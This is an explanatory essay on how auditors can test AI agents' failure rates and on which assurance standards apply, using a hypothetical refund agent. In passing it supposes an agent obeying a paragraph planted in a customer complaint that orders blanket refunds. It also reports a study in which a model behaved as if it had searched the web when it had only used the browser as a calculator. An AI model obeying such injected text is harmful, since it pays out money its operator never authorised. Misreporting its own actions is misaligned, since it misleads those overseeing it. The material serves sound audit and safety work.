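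Suzuki's case for repeatability is better than the short argument. If a system's output varies from run to run, a single difference after an update might come from the update or from chance, and only repeated runs can separate them. Suzuki therefore treats identical output as a strong condition for auditing, though not a legal requirement. This is a good reason to prefer reproducible systems where they are available, but it doesn't show that variation makes an audit impossible, only more expensive. A more serious limit is that the distribution of outputs stays stable only while the system and the mix of requests stay roughly the same.

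### The comparison with human clerks

Auditors have long examined the work of clerks, who are not deterministic either. A clerk might refuse a scuffed pair of shoes on Monday and accept a similar pair on Friday. Auditors don't ask the clerk to reproduce a decision word for word. They sample finished decisions and test controls, such as a supervisor's approval for large refunds. Variation in an agent's outputs therefore does not by itself rule out an audit. In one way the agent is easier to examine, because an auditor can send it the same request 1,000 times, whereas a clerk would soon notice and start repeating the first answer.

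The comparison is weaker for how errors spread. Suppose 100 clerks handle 10,000 requests each, and 2% of requests involve a gift receipt. If one clerk misreads the rule on gift receipts, 200 decisions go wrong. If the agent misreads it, so does every copy of the agent, and 20,000 decisions go wrong, which is 20 times the retailer's limit. An error this common is easy to find, since a random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about 20 examples. The same sample would probably miss a misreading that affects 1 request in 100,000, and a fraudster who discovered it could use it thousands of times. Because errors are shared, the auditor may also learn much less from 1,000 tests of similar requests than from 1,000 independent ones.

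The agent's inputs are also more open-ended. If a customer's complaint contained a paragraph ordering the reader to refund every purchase since 2019, a clerk would probably dismiss it or call a supervisor, but an agent might obey. Auditors can usually assume that a clerk who handles ordinary requests sensibly will also handle strange ones sensibly. They have much less reason to assume this about a language model. So the comparison supports auditing the agent on the kinds of request it normally receives, but gives little assurance about requests that nobody has tried.

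### Which claims survive variation

Claims that describe many decisions at once can still hold when a system's outputs vary. These include claims about rates, such as the retailer's claim that at most 1 in 1,000 decisions breached its policy, and upper bounds, such as the highest breach rate consistent with a sample.

Enforced limits remain auditable for a different reason, which is that they hold whatever the model writes. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting the model's work vary while fixing in advance the check that a result must pass before it takes effect. For example, the retailer's payment software might reject any refund above $200 that no human has approved. The auditor can verify this limit by examining the payment software and the agent's permissions. But such a check covers only the conditions it tests, so five wrongful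 refunds of $190 to the same customer would all pass.

An auditor usually cannot establish exactly what an AI agent would output if a given case were repeated. The auditor can report from the log that the agent refused a certain customer's request on 3 March. To say that the agent would refuse the same request again, the auditor would need deterministic inference, the same model and hardware settings, and every document and tool result that the agent saw. Without these, the auditor can at most report a frequency, for example that the agent refused the request in 93 of 100 trials.

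## What repeated testing can show about a failure rate

A count such as 93 refusals in 100 trials describes a single request. The retailer's claim is about a much lower rate across a million different requests, and nobody can test them all. An auditor can still support the claim from a sample, but only by making several assumptions, which are harder to get right than the arithmetic.

### When every test is clean

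Suppose each test has the same probability p of showing a breach, and no test affects another. The chance that n tests are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. If the agent breached its policy in 1% of tests, 100 tests would all be clean about 37% of the time, so an auditor who saw 100 clean tests couldn't rule out a breach rate of 1%.

For 95% confidence, the auditor chooses n so that an agent exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean result:

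(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

It takes 59 clean tests to support a failure rate below 5%, 299 for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%, the retailer's limit. For small rates, n clean tests support a rate below about 3 ÷ n.

Like the audit risk in the earlier example, the 95% describes the method, not the chance that this particular agent meets the limit.

Auditors have long used this calculation, which they call attribute sampling, for example to check whether invoices have the required approval. The 5% is the detection risk, and in the earlier worked example the retailer's weekly review was good enough to allow 10%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 cuts the sample for a 1% limit from 299 to 230, and the sample for the retailer's limit from 2,995 to 2,302. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU rules for platform audits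 also tie sampling to detection risk.

The calculation is safest when the auditor draws finished decisions at random from complete logs, because the requests are real and random sampling makes the draws independent. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that a sample of posts taken after a platform's moderation leaves out posts the platform has already removed. A refund log could have the same flaw if it omitted decisions that staff reversed before any money moved.

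### When some tests fail

If the sample contains k breaches, the auditor looks for the rate at which k or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time. This is the exact binomial bound, the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With no breaches, it reduces to the earlier formula.

| Breaches found | Tests needed for a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
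|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

The two firms in the earlier example, which found 7 and 11 breaches in samples of 20,000, would get upper bounds of about 0.066% and 0.091%, both below the retailer's limit. A sample of that size would still support the claim with up to 12 breaches.

A larger sample is also fairer to the retailer. If the agent's true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it would have a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a breach. In a test of 20,000 decisions that allows up to 12 breaches, it would pass about 79% of the time.

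The auditor has to fix the test plan in advance. Suppose the auditor finds one breach in 2,995 tests, then extends the sample to 4,742 and finds no more. This gives an agent exactly at the limit two chances to pass, even though the table seems to allow it. The agent's overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and it rises again with every further extension.

### What people conclude from clean tests

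Suppose the agent completes 10,000 test runs without a breach. The upper bound on its breach rate is then about 0.03%, well below the limit. At that rate, the agent would still commit about 300 breaches in a month of 1,000,000 decisions.

People tend to confuse different claims about a result like this. "We saw no breach" describes 10,000 graded outputs, provided the grading was right. "The agent passed the test" means that it met a rule someone chose beforehand, and a lax rule is easy to meet. The insurer needs to know that breaches will be rare in use. This prediction follows from the clean runs only if they were independent, the grader was reliable, the test requests resembled real ones and the agent stays the same.

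No number of clean runs can show that a breach is impossible, because an agent with any breach rate below 100% could pass every test by chance. To support a claim of impossibility, the auditor would need something like the enforced payment limit described earlier, and the claim would cover only the conditions that the limit checks.

### Repeated runs of the same request

The 10,000 runs might consist of 500 different requests sent 20 times each. If the agent handles a request correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the later runs add less information than new requests would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

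design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per request, and ρ measures how closely runs of the same request agree. ρ is 0 if those runs are no more alike than runs of different requests, and 1 if they always match. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5 and the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 10.5, or about 950. Using 950 as the number of independent tests raises the upper bound from 0.03% to about 0.31%, three times the retailer's limit.

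The auditor can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the results can't show whether failures cluster. Unless earlier tests provide a good estimate, the cautious choice is to count only the 500 requests, which gives a bound of about 0.6%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in published tests of language models. Several questions in the reading test DROP can be about the same passage. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The error was about three times as large, so the questions provided about a ninth of the information they had seemed to.

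Repeated runs can still reduce the variance of a score. In Miller's worked example, where questions range evenly from impossible to easy, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

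Failures can depend heavily on small details of the input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took templates for school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. In three examples, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. One model kept making multiplication errors when a fraction in the problem was 2/7. This kind of clustering can make the failure rate misleading when an engineer builds a test set from a few templates, because the set may contain the bad value hundreds of times or not at all. A random sample of real requests avoids this problem because every draw has the same chance of including the bad value.

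### Graders that make mistakes

Grading thousands of decisions by hand is expensive, so auditors may use a language model as the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct decisions that it passes. Together they determine how many decisions it flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

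Solving for the true rate gives a correction from epidemiology, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the agent breaches its policy in exactly 1 decision in 1,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 10,000 decisions, the grader catches 9 of the 10 breaches and wrongly flags about 100 correct decisions. The flagged rate is therefore about 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. Correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity brings the estimate back to 0.1%.

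But this works only if the auditor knows the specificity precisely. If the auditor believed it was 99.1%, the corrected rate would be about 0.21%, twice the limit. At 98.9%, the corrected rate would be slightly negative. To estimate the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would have to grade about 38,000 correct decisions by hand, far more than the 2,995 needed to test the claim without the grader.

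Published examples have the same difficulty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a classifier with a measured specificity of 96.8%, so the corrected rate is set to zero whenever it flags fewer than 3.2% of cases. A grader with that specificity would be useless for testing against a limit of 0.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can make the estimate less accurate when the grader is weak and its measured error rates don't match the cases at hand. A weak grader makes the correction's denominator small, which magnifies any error in those rates.

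Two recent methods at least make this uncertainty visible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for both sampling error and uncertainty about the grader. In one of its examples, about 200 hand-labelled answers are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be precise enough to compare two chatbots, but it is a hundred times the retailer's limit.

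In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the problem into a pass-or-fail test. They measure the grader's accuracy on a small hand-labelled set, run it on a large unlabelled one, and reduce the share of flagged outputs allowed for a pass to account for uncertainty about the grader. Their main illustration uses a failure limit of 25%. For the refund agent, with 10,000 graded decisions and a false-alarm rate measured on 1,000 correct ones, the agent would pass their test only if the grader flagged fewer than about 0.54% of decisions. The grader would flag about 1% even if the agent never made a mistake, so the agent would almost never pass.

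For very low rates, a better approach is to use the model as a filter and have people regrade everything it flags, which in the example is about 109 of 10,000 decisions. Regrading removes the false alarms but doesn't find the breaches the model missed. If people confirmed none of the flags, the upper bound would be 0.03% ÷ 0.9, or about 0.033%. The auditor could estimate the model's sensitivity by planting known breaches among the decisions, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

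### Test requests unlike real ones

The overall breach rate is an average over different kinds of request. Suppose the agent breaches its policy on 4% of requests with gift receipts and never on anything else. If these requests make up 2% of the total, the overall rate is 0.08%, just within the limit. If their share rises to 15% after Christmas, the overall rate rises to 0.6%. An auditor who knows the new share can recalculate the rate from the old tests.

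If the retailer starts selling concert tickets and the tests included none, no formula can use those tests to estimate how often the agent will fail on ticket requests. The agent might handle every ticket refund correctly or get them all wrong, and the test results would be the same. Running more of the old tests would only make the estimate for the old mix of requests more precise. The auditor has to collect ticket requests to test, or exclude them from the conclusion.

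In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how far off such estimates can be. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases.

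The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. Had the two matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they were more accurate where a rate had changed a lot.

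Outside auditors usually lack such logs. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For a retailer whose true rate is 1 in 2,000, an error of that size could change whether the agent appears to pass.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Measuring very rare failures by plain sampling takes many runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 10 million. Several groups have tried to measure rare failures with fewer runs.

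In importance sampling, the tester picks cases that are likely to fail, then gives each failure less weight to make up for it. For example, an auditor might test 1,000 gift-receipt requests and 1,000 others, and find breaches in 40 (4%) of the first group and none in the second. The raw breach rate is 2%, but gift receipts are only 2% of real requests, so the weighted estimate is 0.02 × 4%, or 0.08%. The auditor still couldn't support the retailer's claim, because 1,000 clean tests of the other requests are consistent with a breach rate of up to 0.3% in that group.

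Kim and colleagues use an algorithm that learns which inputs are likely to cause failures. In their best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision, though in another case the reduction was less than fourfold. They also found that models with over 99.9% accuracy could differ in failure rate by a factor of 2.4. They could use the method only where they knew the probability of every input, which is much harder to know for customers' complaints than for maths templates.

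The same idea works for a single request whose answer varies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. To avoid so many runs, the researchers altered the model internally to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a retailer that rents its model seldom has.

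Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only ordinary access to a model. They split a rare event into more common steps. For example, if 1 prompt in 10 produces a long reply, 1 in 10 of those replies is very long, and 1 in 10 of the very long replies is extremely long, then the probability of an extremely long reply is 1 in 1,000. They estimated such probabilities with as few as 200 runs, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts came from a mathematical procedure that strings tokens together, not from customers, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

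In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each query in the small set, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend it to predict p for the worst query in the larger set. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. A forecast with a tenfold error can still help a developer decide where to look, but it is too imprecise for an auditor who needs to determine whether a rate is above or below 1 in 1,000.

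It is also hard to produce realistic failures on demand. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion responses from a small model to see what its rare behaviours look like, then compared them with what various methods produced. The behaviours had probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000. Methods that needed few runs, such as instructing the model to misbehave, produced unrealistic examples. Training the model on real examples gave much more realistic results but could take millions of runs. None of the methods was accurate with few runs. For now, auditors can use these techniques to find failures and plan their sampling, but a random sample is a safer basis for a pass-or-fail conclusion.

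### Very low failure rates

Some failures are so serious that even a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 is too high. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. They also searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed there were at most ten new kinds and that their search would notice any that appeared at least ten times. On those assumptions, finding none ruled out only kinds that occur in more than 0.00286% of conversations, or about 1 in 35,000.

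Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten that to 34 years, but fixing any fault would change the software, so the test would have to start again.

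Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't avoid this problem by combining several programs that each fail rarely. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the two researchers say that engineers can't assume independence, since separately written programs may fail on the same difficult inputs, and that testing for independence takes as long as testing the combined system.

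For the refund agent, testing can support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 with relatively few test decisions. Supporting a claim that it leaks customer data at most once in a billion decisions would take 3 billion decisions without a leak, and the retailer makes only 12 million a year.

Bayesians reply that auditors rarely start without evidence. They may have results from an earlier version, or know that the payment software blocks certain errors. Bayes' theorem combines this prior evidence with the test results. If auditors start by treating every breach rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, they need 2,994 clean tests to reach a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, almost the same number as before. If the prior evidence is equivalent to 2,000 clean tests, they need only 994 more.

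It is hard to decide how much weight to give the prior evidence. Suppose two auditors agree that the agent's breach rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500. The first thinks there is a 20% chance that it is the higher rate, and the second thinks 50%. After 1,000 clean tests, the first auditor puts that chance at 3.6% and the second at 13%. If they require it to be below 5%, only the first would approve the agent. The second would need about 550 more clean tests.

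*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies Bayesian methods to language models. It defines reliability over the mix of tasks a model is given in practice and treats those tasks as independent. That assumption fails for agents whose earlier actions affect later ones through memory or tools.

When the target failure rate is extremely low, confidence that a system meets it depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with almost no information and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of lasting another t hours. A few thousand hours of testing can make people confident of a rate of one failure in a billion hours only if they were nearly confident of it already. The Bayesian reply therefore works well when the target is modest and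 outsiders can check the prior evidence, but for very low rates it mostly moves the argument from the tests to the prior.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless cars have a far longer record than most AI systems. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Human drivers would have had hundreds of injury crashes over that distance, so chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The main doubts are about the comparison, because Waymo made it itself and had to match its cars to human drivers on similar roads.

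The record shows much less about deaths. Even if the cars had caused none in 270 million miles, the 3 ÷ n rule would only show that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the average for human drivers in the United States. The low number of injury crashes makes a much lower death rate plausible, but that is an inference from one kind of harm to another.

Waymo's record over 270 million miles is even weaker evidence about situations the cars have seldom met. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not have changed its injury figures. The average failure rate can be low even if the cars handle a rare situation badly every time. If road closures became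 ten times as common, the 270 million miles would be a poor guide to the new rate.

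## What the auditor examines, and against which standards

An auditor can examine a system's behaviour (its failure rate, for example), the controls around the system, or the way the organisation manages its AI. A company may call itself "audited" after any of these, and most published standards cover only controls or management.

### Behaviour, controls and management

For the refund agent, the retailer could make one claim of each kind about the month of March:

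| Subject matter | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | At most 1 in 1,000 of the agent's refund decisions breached the refund policy | A random sample of logged decisions, graded against the policy |
| Controls | The payment software blocked every refund above $200 that no human had approved | The software's settings and change history; the auditor's own attempts to push through a $201 refund; a comparison of all March refunds above $200 with the approval records |
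| Management | The retailer ran a management system for AI that met ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, training records, minutes of reviews, internal audits, and interviews with the people in charge |

Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. The agent might have made only 300 mistakes in a million decisions even though an engineer had switched off the payment limit for a week, some large refunds had gone out without approval, and nobody at the retailer was responsible for AI. Or the payment limit might have worked all month while the agent wrongly refused 1 in 50 small requests, which the limit doesn't check. If an engineer had built the limit on their own initiative, the retailer could have this control without a management system.

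The management could also be good while the agent performed badly. Suppose the managers had assessed the risks, trained the staff, noticed a rise in complaints and scheduled a fix for April, as their procedures required. In March, the agent breached the policy in 1 decision in 50, and a faulty update let through a dozen large refunds. The management claim could still be true, because the standard is about whether an organisation looks for its problems and corrects them.

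Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* recommends combining these kinds of evidence. In its example, a fictional lender uses software to score loan applicants. "Qualitative" testing covers the lender's governance, data handling and human oversight, while "quantitative" testing examines the software's outputs for errors, bias and inconsistency. The labels are a little misleading, because an auditor can also test controls quantitatively by counting how often they fail. Evidence about a simple control can be stronger than evidence about behaviour, because a computer can compare every large refund in March with the approval records, but people can grade only a sample of the agent's decisions.

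### Which criteria are suitable

ISAE 3000 sets five tests for criteria. Criteria are relevant if the result helps users make decisions, and complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. They are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. They are neutral if they don't bias the result, and understandable if their meaning is clear to users.

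The claim "the system is safe" is relevant, since the insurer and the regulator both care about safety, but it fails the other tests. Without a list of harms, nobody can tell whether an examination was complete. Two auditors could study the same month of decisions and reach opposite conclusions. The retailer could decide afterwards which incidents count, so the claim isn't neutral. People may also understand "safe" differently, as the insurer may be thinking of money and the regulator of customers' data.

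A further problem with "the system is fair" is that reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger customers request refunds, and the policy entitles 800 of the older customers and 600 of the younger ones to their money. An agent that followed the policy perfectly would be fair as measured by error rates, which would be zero for both groups. But it would fail the four-fifths rule, a rough check that US regulators use for discrimination in hiring, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The agent would approve 60% of the younger customers and 80% of the older ones, and 60 ÷ 80 is only 75%. To approve 70% of both groups, it would have to refuse 100 older customers who were owed refunds and pay 100 younger ones who were not. A retailer that hasn't committed to a measure in advance can choose whichever one its agent passes.

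"At most 1 in 1,000 decisions breaches policy" is a much better claim, provided the retailer wrote its counting rules before it saw the results. It is relevant to both users and fairly easy to understand, but harder to make reliable than it looks. Suppose two graders apply the rules to the same 10,000 decisions and disagree about 50 of them. They agree 99.5% of the time, but the 50 disputed decisions are five times the 10 breaches the limit allows. The retailer would have to tighten its rules or appoint someone to settle disagreements. The claim may also be incomplete for the insurer, who needs to know how much the breaches cost as well as how many there are.

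*Closing the AI trust gap* (2025), a joint paper from the AICPA and Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada, treats the lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles to AI assurance. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the paper warns that without them, any conclusion about fairness or explainability is open to individual interpretation. It suggests that either the company being examined or the party commissioning the work could select the criteria, and that the commissioning party would be responsible for deciding whether they suit its purposes.

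If the retailer commissions the audit, it could therefore both select and approve the criteria. That is a risk to neutrality, so the auditor has to judge the criteria independently. CPA Canada and the AICPA also stand to benefit if the market for AI assurance grows. Sibayan (2025), in *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*, reports their view that accountants are uniquely placed to provide this assurance, though they accept that an accountant may need to bring in data scientists or AI engineers.

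### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation sets its own objectives and selects its own controls, but it has to justify leaving out any listed in the standard's annex. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for AI systems. The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers, so the retailer's certificate might apply to its marketing software but not to the refund agent.

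Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI), which issues these certificates, calls it the most widely used AI standard. In ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), he distinguishes testing, which covers products, from certification, which covers the organisation.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for the certifiers. It covers matters such as auditor competence, and accreditation bodies can use it when they check a certifier's work. It should make certificates more consistent, but they still won't cover the behaviour of individual AI systems. Compact notes that nobody has yet aligned the standard with broader frameworks such as ISAE 3000.

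### SOC 2 and the AICPA's proposals

A SOC 2 report is an auditor's report on the controls at a company that runs systems or handles data for others. The retailer is therefore more likely to receive one from its cloud provider or model developer than to commission one. The auditor measures the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report must cover security, and the other four are optional.

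Processing integrity is probably the most useful category for a buyer of an AI service, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A buyer who sees only "SOC 2" can't tell whether the report covers this category. Even if it does, the auditor gives an opinion on controls, and the report need not contain an error rate. The audit firm Schellman acknowledges that the existing criteria were not designed to cover all the risks specific to AI.

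In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria that address AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft includes new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The existing criteria describe points of focus as important characteristics of a criterion, which may help managers design controls and auditors evaluate them (AICPA, 2020).

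The most detailed account of the draft, *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), comes from a company that sells compliance software. According to Fitzgerald, the draft would reduce the number of criteria from 61 to 50, none of them specifically about AI. By one count, 17 would have points of focus that mention AI. For example, an auditor looking at access controls would consider prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in its input. An auditor looking at vendor management would consider models from outside developers.

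Points of focus are not individually required, so a company could get a favourable report without a control for each one. But auditors use them to plan their tests, so Fitzgerald expects more questions from auditors about AI. According to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being developed. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027.

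The AICPA's other proposals, from February and March 2026, concern its attestation standards, which govern how an auditor carries out an engagement, whatever the criteria. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes three layers of standards: one section that applies to every engagement, others for types of engagement such as an examination or a review, and others for particular subject matters. The drafts would add two subject-matter sections on sustainability information and none on AI. Demand may explain this choice, since 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 obtained outside assurance on at least part of it.

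An American auditor of the refund agent would therefore use the general sections, which the drafts would revise for engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. The lack of an AI section is a fairly small problem, because the general sections are meant to work for any subject matter. The auditor needs good criteria much more than an AI section, and the attestation drafts don't supply criteria for AI.

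### European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating behaviour. For high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, it requires risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't define that level. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC must fill in such details through harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

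The standards are late. The Commission asked for them by April 2025, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. The delay was a major reason for postponing the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

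The first draft to reach public consultation, prEN 18286, is about a provider's quality management, so it mainly covers process. Others in the series cover topics closer to behaviour, such as accuracy, robustness and bias. Compact argues that auditors don't have to wait for these standards, because they can already test a system's outputs and examine its controls. It also warns that ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 alone can't provide the assurance that the Act requires.

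Even if the standards were finished, an outside audit would not be guaranteed. The Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system assess its own compliance, and a self-assessment would not qualify as assurance under ISAE 3000. The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because the Act doesn't list refund decisions among the high-risk uses.

### The dispute over process standards

Defenders of standards like ISO/IEC 42001 argue for examining management because certifiers can do so consistently across industries. A certifier can look for a risk assessment in much the same way at a hospital and a retailer, but a limit on wrong refunds doesn't apply to a radiology system. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, who spoke alongside McGarr, said that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly how it will be used. A finding of good management may also stay useful for longer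 than a test result, because a well-run company should retest its system after each update.

Tests of outputs can miss problems in the organisation behind an AI system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes auditors' failure to understand these organisations to a heavy focus on model outcomes. An auditor who finds that the refund agent mishandles gift receipts may not discover that the retailer has no procedure for fixing the problem.

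Critics reply that buyers mistake a certificate for proof that the product behaves well. Something similar happened when the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse for more than a decade. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, which it hid during audits. The case isn't typical because the fraud was deliberate, but laboratory tests on implants bought from ordinary suppliers would have been much more likely to expose it than an announced factory visit.

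The dispute depends partly on whether better management makes systems behave better, and there is little direct evidence on this for AI. Kim and colleagues developed a method that examines both process and outcomes, which they consider complementary but incomplete signals of quality. They tried it on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They assume that good processes influence how a system behaves, and say that proving this would require long-term studies in many fields.

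For a buyer choosing a product, the critics have the better argument. Process standards may do well on reliability, but they are not very relevant to someone who wants to know how often the agent makes mistakes. They may also be less reliable than they seem, since two certified retailers can have quite different objectives and controls. A certificate is more useful to an insurer who wants to know whether the retailer would notice and fix a problem. It would help if certifiers had to state on each certificate whether they had tested any system's behaviour. Some newer schemes, such as the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, do include product tests.

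### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, and researchers have begun adapting them to AI. The retailer could use one to combine evidence about behaviour, controls and management.

Suppose the retailer claims that wrongful payments by the agent will cost no more than about $200,000 a month. Tests of the agent's behaviour support a breach rate of at most 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 breaches a month. The payment limit stops the agent from paying more than $200 without human approval. So even if every breach were a wrongful payment of $200, the total would be about $200,000. The retailer's procedures require new tests before anyone changes the model or the policy, which is some reason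 to expect the breach rate to stay the same next month.

Setting out the argument this way shows how it could fail. If the payment limit stops working, there is no ceiling on the cost of each breach. If staff skip the tests after an update, the breach rate may be out of date. An auditor could give a conclusion on each supporting claim, but a conclusion on the whole argument would be harder to give because two competent auditors might disagree about whether it is convincing.

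A common objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. A British inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), had already found a case of this. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

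Leveson would reverse the task and have analysts try to show how the system could cause harm. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University propose making doubts part of the argument. The people making the argument list the reasons each claim might be false, and become more confident only as they eliminate them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues recommend that a separate team write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to consider alongside the safety case.

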